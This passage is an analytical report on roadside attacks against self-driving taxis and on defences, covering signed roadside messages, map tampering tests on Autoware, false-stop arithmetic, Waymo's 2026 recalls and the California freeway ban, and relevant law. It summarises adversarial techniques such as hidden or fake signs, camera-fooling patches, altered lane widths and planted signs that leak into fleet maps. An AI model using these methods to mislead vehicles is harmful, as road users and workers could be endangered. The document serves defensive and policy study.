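A list protects against any attack that depends on a particular place, such as a false lane at a known junction or boxes that exploit a flaw in the planner, even if nobody understands how the attack works. But the company has to learn of the attack first, and the attacker can move to another street. Someone who wants to deny service could also cause enough trouble to get a street listed, and the company's own rule would then keep the fleet out after the attacker had left. Each entry therefore needs an expiry or review date.

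A stricter version would allow the car only on a list of permitted roads. Mind Matters called such roads "virtual rails". They would have signs warning people that the cars might have no driver, beacons showing the car where the road was and perhaps what condition it was in, a public map updated whenever the road changed, and places at the end where cars could wait. Robotaxis already stay within their service area, but they use ordinary streets without this equipment. Adding it would give the car more evidence than a camera and a map provide, but somebody would have to pay to equip every street in the service.

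### Messages from the roadside

A transmitter at the junction could broadcast the position of a stop sign or the current colour of a light. If the road agency signs each message digitally, the car can verify the sender and ignore messages from anyone else.

In *WIP* (2022, short for "work in progress"), Luo, Wang and colleagues examined which published attacks such infrastructure could help detect. They sorted the attacks by what the roadside equipment would have to do.

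Signs and lights are the simplest case. The survey found eight attacks that hid signs, four that created false signs and three that changed the colour a car read from a light. The road agency decides what these signs and lights mean, so a message from the agency can expose all 15 attacks. The message takes less than a tenth of a second to arrive, and the transmitter can reach a car 200 metres before a stop sign. At 30 mph, the car would take about 15 seconds to cover that distance.

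For pedestrians and vehicles, the roadside needs its own cameras or lidar. Luo and colleagues calculated how accurate these must be from a lane 2.7 metres wide and a car 2.12 metres wide. If the roadside equipment wrongly places an obstacle outside the lane, the car can still avoid it as long as the error is no more than

2.7 − 2.12 = 0.58 metres.

To reveal an attack on the car's positioning, the roadside equipment must locate the car to within half that distance, 0.29 metres, because a centred car has only that much room on each side. The car would identify itself among the vehicles the equipment detects, then keep track of itself in the equipment's data. This works only if nobody is already attacking the car's positioning when it makes the first match.

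Luo and colleagues tested two detectors on a real road with more than a kilometre of roadside lidar coverage. The median errors were 0.68 and 0.82 metres, more than twice the limit for locating a car, and errors grew with distance from the sensor. The researchers always counted the detection nearest to the car's true position, which a working system could not do, so its errors would, if anything, be larger. They hoped that newer detectors and training on roadside data would improve accuracy. As tested, the equipment could not have caught a small but dangerous shift in the car's estimated position.

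Roadside sensors can be fooled in the same ways as a car's sensors. They are easier to target because an attacker doesn't have to allow for a moving camera. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes patches that hide pedestrians from cameras mounted high above the street. In physical tests, the attack succeeded 74.8% of the time against one common detector, but this figure measures the effect on the detector, not on any car's driving. A digital signature would not help, because the equipment would put a valid signature on a report that omitted the pedestrian.

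If a car must have a valid message before it crosses, an attacker can halt it by jamming the radio. If it falls back on its camera when no message arrives, an attacker who jams the radio and hides the sign can cause the original error again. The car can still obey a stop sign recorded in its stored map when no message arrives, but the map can't show the current colour of a traffic light.

### Maps that are out of date

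All the map-based rules depend on how quickly somebody notices that the street has changed. *Trust, but Verify* (2022) used five months of fleet data from several cities to look for changes such as removed crosswalks and repainted lanes. The researchers divided each map into squares 30 metres wide and found that up to seven in every thousand may change in that time.

A car crosses about 54 such squares in a mile, so with a map five months old and the highest rate of change, it would meet a changed square about every 2.7 miles. To meet only one every 2,000 miles, the car would need a map no more than about five hours old, assuming changes build up steadily. Some changes would not affect the car's lane, so the map could probably be older than that.

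A fleet can come close to this because only one car has to discover each change. Waymo said in 2020 that its cars compare live sensor data with the map, reroute if the road has changed, and inform the operations centre and the other cars at once. The company had automated most of the process, but its mapping team checked some changes before the fleet received them.

Templeton made an optimistic argument from the same idea, assuming that road authorities log 99% of construction zones in advance, that 90% of the first cars to reach unlogged zones have a passenger who can help, and that a data connection is available 99% of the time. Only one zone in 100,000 would then leave a car without a warning, a passenger who can help or a connection. If cars could handle 99.9% of those zones alone, one zone in 100 million would leave a car unable to proceed.

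These figures were guesses, and Templeton invited readers to change them. Multiplying them also assumes that the failures are unrelated, which they were not in the San Francisco power cut. An attacker would have no reason to log a false construction zone and would want to choose a place where the car will be alone. The argument is fair for ordinary roadworks, but it is not an estimate of how often an attack would succeed.

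Temporary roadworks also limit what a rule based on the map can require. An old lane line may still be in the map while cones direct traffic across it. A car that followed the stored lane would drive into the works, and one that stopped whenever the road differed from the map would block traffic. Templeton suggested that a road worker could walk up to a car that couldn't work out where to go and wave for it to follow. That would be quick, but unless the car checked who was waving, anyone could lead it away.

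### Tampering with the map

If cars rely on the map rather than the camera, attackers also have a reason to change the map. A false entry in a shared map affects every car that downloads it, so it can reach more cars than a false sign on one street.

In *WIP*, Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), a different group from LaneGuard's, tested the effect on Autoware in a simulator. They took a map of a Tokyo district and widened one lane at a junction, but left the simulated road unchanged. On that road, the lane was about three metres wide and the car 1.9 metres, so a car in the middle of the lane had roughly half a metre on each side.

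| Lane width in the altered map | Largest gap between normal and altered planned paths | Largest gap between normal and altered driven paths |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 metres | 0.52 metres | 0.60 metres |
| 4.0 metres | 0.76 metres | 0.84 metres |
| 4.5 metres | 1.03 metres | 1.10 metres |
| 5.0 metres | 1.27 metres | The car stopped early |

The figures from the driving tests are averages of three runs. When the researchers also added a false centre line, the car followed it closely. Autoware takes its lanes from the map, which protects it from a dirty road patch but makes it vulnerable to this attack. A car that also checked the lane with its cameras might notice the error, and Sato and colleagues expect tampering to do the most damage where snow or worn paint hides the real lines.

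How long a false entry lasts depends on its type. The researchers cite update intervals of days to weeks for lanes and signs, and weeks to months for the underlying base map. They recommend digitally signing updates and checking for inconsistent roads before releasing a map.

Signatures stop a stranger from sending a false update, but some false data would come from the company's own cars. If a fleet's cars report a planted sign, an automated system may add it to the map, and the company will then sign and distribute the error. The attacker needs no access to any computer, so this counts as a roadside attack. Waymo's human checks are a sensible precaution, though each check keeps the old map in use a little longer. Public maps are more exposed because anyone can edit them, and this is a weakness for LaneGuard, which relies on one.

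### Two thousand stops a week

Even an accurate rule can produce mostly needless stops if attacks are rare. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, meets one innocent mismatch with the map every 2,000 miles, and suffers five attacks a week. If the rule stops the car at every mismatch and catches all five attacks, it also causes 2,000 needless stops a week.

The fleet then stops 2,000 times for innocent reasons and five times for attacks, so attacks cause only about one stop in 400. If better maps cut the innocent mismatches to one every 20,000 miles, the fleet would stop 205 times, and attacks would still cause only one stop in 41.

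The needless stops might be worthwhile if each attack would otherwise kill someone and each stop did no harm. But a stopped car can itself cause a crash. Let *q* be the chance that an attack would cause a crash without the rule, and *p* the chance that a stop causes one. The rule prevents more crashes than it causes only if

5*q* > 2,005*p*, or *p* < *q* / 401.

If one in ten attacks would have caused a crash, the rule helps only if fewer than about one in 4,000 stops causes one. Stops on a quiet street with a parking bay may be that safe, but stops in a freeway lane may well not be.

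If each stop lasts ten minutes, the fleet also loses 334 hours a week, and the cars may be in somebody's way for much of that time. Doubling the number of attacks would add only five stops, so most of the lost time comes from the map and the streets rather than from attackers.

### Slowing, rerouting and asking for help

Most mismatches call for a milder response than a hard stop. A car that slows from 30 to 15 mph for 100 metres loses about seven and a half seconds. Over 2,005 mismatches, the delay adds up to roughly four hours a week instead of 334. With half a second to respond and hard braking on a dry road, the car's stopping distance falls from about 18 metres to six. Slowing gives the sensors and the planner more time to avoid cross traffic, although running a hidden stop sign is still unsafe.

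A car can reroute easily if it detects the problem before the last turning. Templeton noted that empty cars do not need to hurry and that a taxi company can send another car from a different direction. The whole fleet may then avoid the street, so a false sign can still close it to robotaxis until someone checks the sign.

Remote staff can settle many mismatches at a glance, because it takes no special training to recognise a man in a stop-sign T-shirt or a stop sign covered with stickers. At a minute each, 2,005 requests would take about 33 hours of staff time a week, which is manageable unless they all arrive together, as requests did in the San Francisco power cut. But with about 400 innocent requests for each attack, staff may start approving requests out of habit.

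The car should slow down or stop somewhere safe before it asks remote staff for help. In a Senate hearing reported by Futurism, a Waymo representative said that these staff "provide guidance" and never drive the vehicles. Senator Ed Markey objected that the information they receive might be out of date. At 30 mph, a one-second delay puts the car 13 metres past the position staff see on the screen. The delay hardly matters if the car is stationary, unless someone steps in front of it.

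Before it gives up, Templeton's car can follow the vehicles ahead, ask a passenger to point to the right path on a screen, or have a remote worker draw a path for the next 100 metres. Other traffic can also help the car detect an attack, because human drivers will mostly ignore a stop sign on a T-shirt and obey a real one with stickers on it. This evidence is weaker at night on an empty road, and some drivers run red lights, so it should not override a mapped sign.

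The car's response can also depend on whether a sign is missing from the road or from the map. If a mapped stop sign is missing from the road, the car can stop as usual, drive on and report the problem. If the car detects an unmapped stop sign, it can stop, give way and then continue, as at any other stop sign. A false stop sign would then delay the car by only a few seconds on a city street, though even a short stop could be dangerous on a freeway. A false "road closed" sign is harder to handle, because obeying it means turning back or waiting for someone to confirm that the road is open.

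## Waymo's closed-lane failures and the freeway ban of 2026

In 2026 Waymo's cars drove into floodwater and, many times, into closed freeway lanes. The company responded by keeping them off roads where this might happen again. No attacker caused these failures, but they show how a fleet handles a known road segment that no longer matches its map, and what the company loses by excluding that road.

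Waymo reported the failures as recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so it can address the defect by updating their software or limiting where they drive.

| Recall | Vehicles | Failure | Interim limit | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | 3,791 | Car slowed for floodwater but did not stop | No driving where and when faster roads might flood | Unfinished in May |
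| Construction zones, June | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway works at speed | Freeway restrictions | On all cars by 29 June |
| Closed lanes, November | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes and kept going | No freeways | Unfinished in late November |
| Manual traffic control, November | 4,488 | Car stopped following an officer's signal | None reported | Finished on 6 November |

### Slowing down for a flood

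On 20 April an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The car's perception system worked correctly, but its planner was at fault because it slowed the car and then drove into the water anyway. A hard-fail rule against entering water of uncertain depth would have stopped this car, but it would also stop cars at harmless puddles that look deep.

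As an interim remedy, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes on the day of the incident to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely, rather than relying on the cars' own decisions. It also suspended its service in San Antonio. More than three weeks later, its cars were driving there again but not yet carrying customers, according to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026).

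In a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) noted that Waymo was still developing a permanent fix and asked for an amended report describing it. The interim limits concerned faster roads, and in November several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco.

### Closed ramps and coned lanes

The construction-zone recall covers two kinds of mistake, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One kind occurred in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

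On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes that were under construction. Waymo said the cars may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone, failed to recognise the zone, or both. A couple said that their car sped through a construction zone that month with police following, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

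These causes need different fixes. Better perception would help a car that fails to recognise a closure, but not one that recognises it and enters anyway to avoid another hazard. A fixed rule never to cross a line of cones would keep the second car out, but crossing into an empty closed lane may be the safest response when a lorry stops suddenly in the open lane. Waymo therefore changed how the software weighs construction zones against other hazards. This leaves the car some discretion, so an attacker might still be able to get it to enter a closed lane by making the open one look dangerous.

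A stored map could have helped in Phoenix, because the roadworks there were planned. Waymo has since changed its operations to identify such works in advance. It did not specify whether the Bay Area closures were announced beforehand. If they weren't, the map would have shown an open lane, and the cones would have been the main evidence that it was closed.

The cars failed to respond to real signs and cones, the opposite of their error in Arizona, where they stopped for a stop sign on a T-shirt. Making a car respond more readily to cones reduces this danger, but it also makes the car easier to hold in place with cones, as a man did in Denver.

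Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. It began installing new software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, so the restriction lasted at least 37 days. Passengers may have waited longer, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the restart only on 29 July. The new software was meant to recognise roadworks better and to slow the car whenever it might already be inside them. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered roadworks.

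### The update of 6 November

Waymo's cars continued to enter closed lanes after the June software update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's next filing, 26E086, lists eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but three days later three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

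Waymo has not explained in detail why the update did not stop the failures. According to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), the update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". This suggests that Waymo was trying to make its cars encounter fewer closed lanes, for instance by routing them around known roadworks. But the defect was that the cars did not properly recognise and avoid the closed lanes they encountered. If the update worked that way, a car that came across a closure missing from Waymo's data could still make the same mistake.

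Sources disagree on the date of the three entries on Route 101 near Burlingame, which affects whether they count against the update. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Long Beach Post, gives 5 November, which would put them before the update. The filing gives 9 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) fits the filing, since on 17 November it placed the entries in the previous week.

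Waymo could not have learned much from the three days without an incident after the update. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four or five days. If they happened independently, the fleet had roughly an even chance of going three days without one even if the update did nothing. Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and about four and a half months to be equally confident of a tenfold fall. Engineers can test an update much faster in simulation, but only on closures they have thought to simulate.

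Waymo had the same difficulty with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after the company reported that the fix was in place, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

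### When the officer disappears from view

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day as 26E086, for junctions where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November, the same date as the unsuccessful closed-lane update.

A car in this situation needs a memory like the one Wang and colleagues found in production cars, which treated a sign as still in force after it went out of sight. In the safest version, an order to stop would stay in force until the officer gave a new order, while permission to go would lapse as soon as the car lost sight of the officer.

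The car has to decide whose directions to obey. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer. The car could refuse to pass a red light on a hand signal alone, but then it would block the junction whenever a real officer was directing traffic at a broken light. If the car remembers orders to stop, an impostor could also order it to stop and then walk away, leaving it stuck. A time limit on these orders would help, because the car could ask remote staff what to do once the limit expired.

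### California's ban and the national pause

The day after the three entries, a Waymo car encountered a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, in which a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. The Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Signs and maps don't show traffic breaks, so the car had to infer from the police car's movement that the road ahead was closed. Hogan also found the manoeuvre confusing the first time, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

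On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered roadworks where people and equipment were present. The order covers both passenger rides and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It will stay in place until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained staff in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

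After the department announced the ban on 17 November, Waymo confirmed that it had temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company wanted to evaluate its performance. This restriction became the interim remedy for the closed-lane recall.

The pause is a reliable but crude fail-safe rule. It keeps cars out of closed freeway lanes by keeping them off freeways altogether, including stretches with no roadworks, and it does nothing about closed lanes on ordinary streets.

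After the earlier incidents, three cars in a closed lane and a fourth behind a police car were enough to end freeway service across the country. An attacker who could cause a few similar mistakes might achieve the same result, because regulators would have good reason to act before anyone knew whether the mistakes were accidental.

### What it costs to leave out the freeways

Waymo had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas instead of 13.

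Both fractions understate how much of the service was affected, because the five areas include Waymo's largest markets. When Waymo first opened freeway rides to the public, four of these areas had 2,400 of its 2,500 cars, or 96%, according to CBT News' *Waymo launches first U.S. driverless freeway rides in major cities*. The share is probably lower now, since Waymo has added cars and cities.

No public figures appear to exist for how many rides Waymo has lost to the pause or how much longer trips now take. As a rough example, ten miles takes ten minutes on a freeway at 60 mph and 24 minutes on streets at an average of 25 mph. If one ride in five included such a stretch and the average ride took 20 minutes before the pause, the average would rise to nearly 23 minutes, and each car could complete about 12% fewer rides in a day.

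The loss is worst on long trips. Waymo extended its Bay Area service to San Jose and its airport when it launched freeway rides, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. San Jose is about 45 miles from San Francisco. At the speeds in the example, the trip would take 45 minutes by freeway and an hour and 48 minutes by street, and few passengers would choose the street route.

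Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that held on freeways, passengers who switched to ordinary taxis because of the pause would be less safe. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the closed-lane incidents, and describes its recalls as a normal part of improving the system.

This argument deserves weight because the entries were rare. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, so the 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November amount to roughly one every two million miles. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, but Waymo has not published the mileage needed to calculate it. A ban that protects a few road workers from a small risk could, in principle, expose many more passengers to a larger one.

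However, the 95% figure is an average over all of Waymo's driving, most of it probably on slower roads, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are among road workers on a freeway. The lack of collisions is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the June and November filings list only 24 entries between them. Even if all 24 were independent, having no collisions would be consistent with a rate as high as 12% per entry. They may not have been, since several of the cars entered the same works on the same day. The passengers had at least chosen to ride in a Waymo car, but the workers were relying on the cones to keep cars out. A temporary freeway ban therefore seems reasonable, though excluding only freeways with works in progress would disrupt the service much less, if Waymo could obtain a reliable list.

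### What the law requires against roadside attacks

The US recall system could address a weakness that an attacker exposed. A company must recall a vehicle whose defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and a car that drives through cones may have such a defect regardless of who put them there. But the company could argue that the attacker, not the car, created the danger. Recalls are also slow. The first Phoenix entry was on 11 April, but Waymo's recall report was dated 12 June, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). California acted faster after the November entries, using its control over permits to ban the cars from freeways within two days.

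No U.S. federal vehicle standard requires protection against roadside attacks. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against safety standards for things such as brakes and lights. In its voluntary *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), NHTSA asked manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras, and false lidar and radar signals. These include many of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated.

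United Nations Regulation No. 155, which the European Union and Japan apply, is binding. Before an authority approves a new type of vehicle, the manufacturer must assess the cybersecurity risks and show how it has dealt with them. However, the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection against threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components. The threats it lists are mostly things like hacked servers, false messages and malicious software. The listed threat most similar to a roadside attack is tampering with the information a sensor collects, and the regulation's example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor.

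Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so an authority could ask how a car would respond to a projected image of a pedestrian or a sign with stickers on it. But the regulation includes no test for either. The United States does not apply the regulation, so Waymo's American fleet does not have to comply with it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 could work better against roadside attacks because it calls for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car that stopped on a motorway for a picture that would not fool a careful driver might fail that test, even if nobody had tampered with its electronics. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027.

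In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 already covers some attackers. It is an offence to deliberately put something on a road, or to interfere with traffic signs or signals, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Prosecutors do not have to prove damage, which was the obstacle in Denver. They do have to show a danger of injury or serious property damage, so someone who put cones around a parked robotaxi on a quiet street might not be guilty of this offence.
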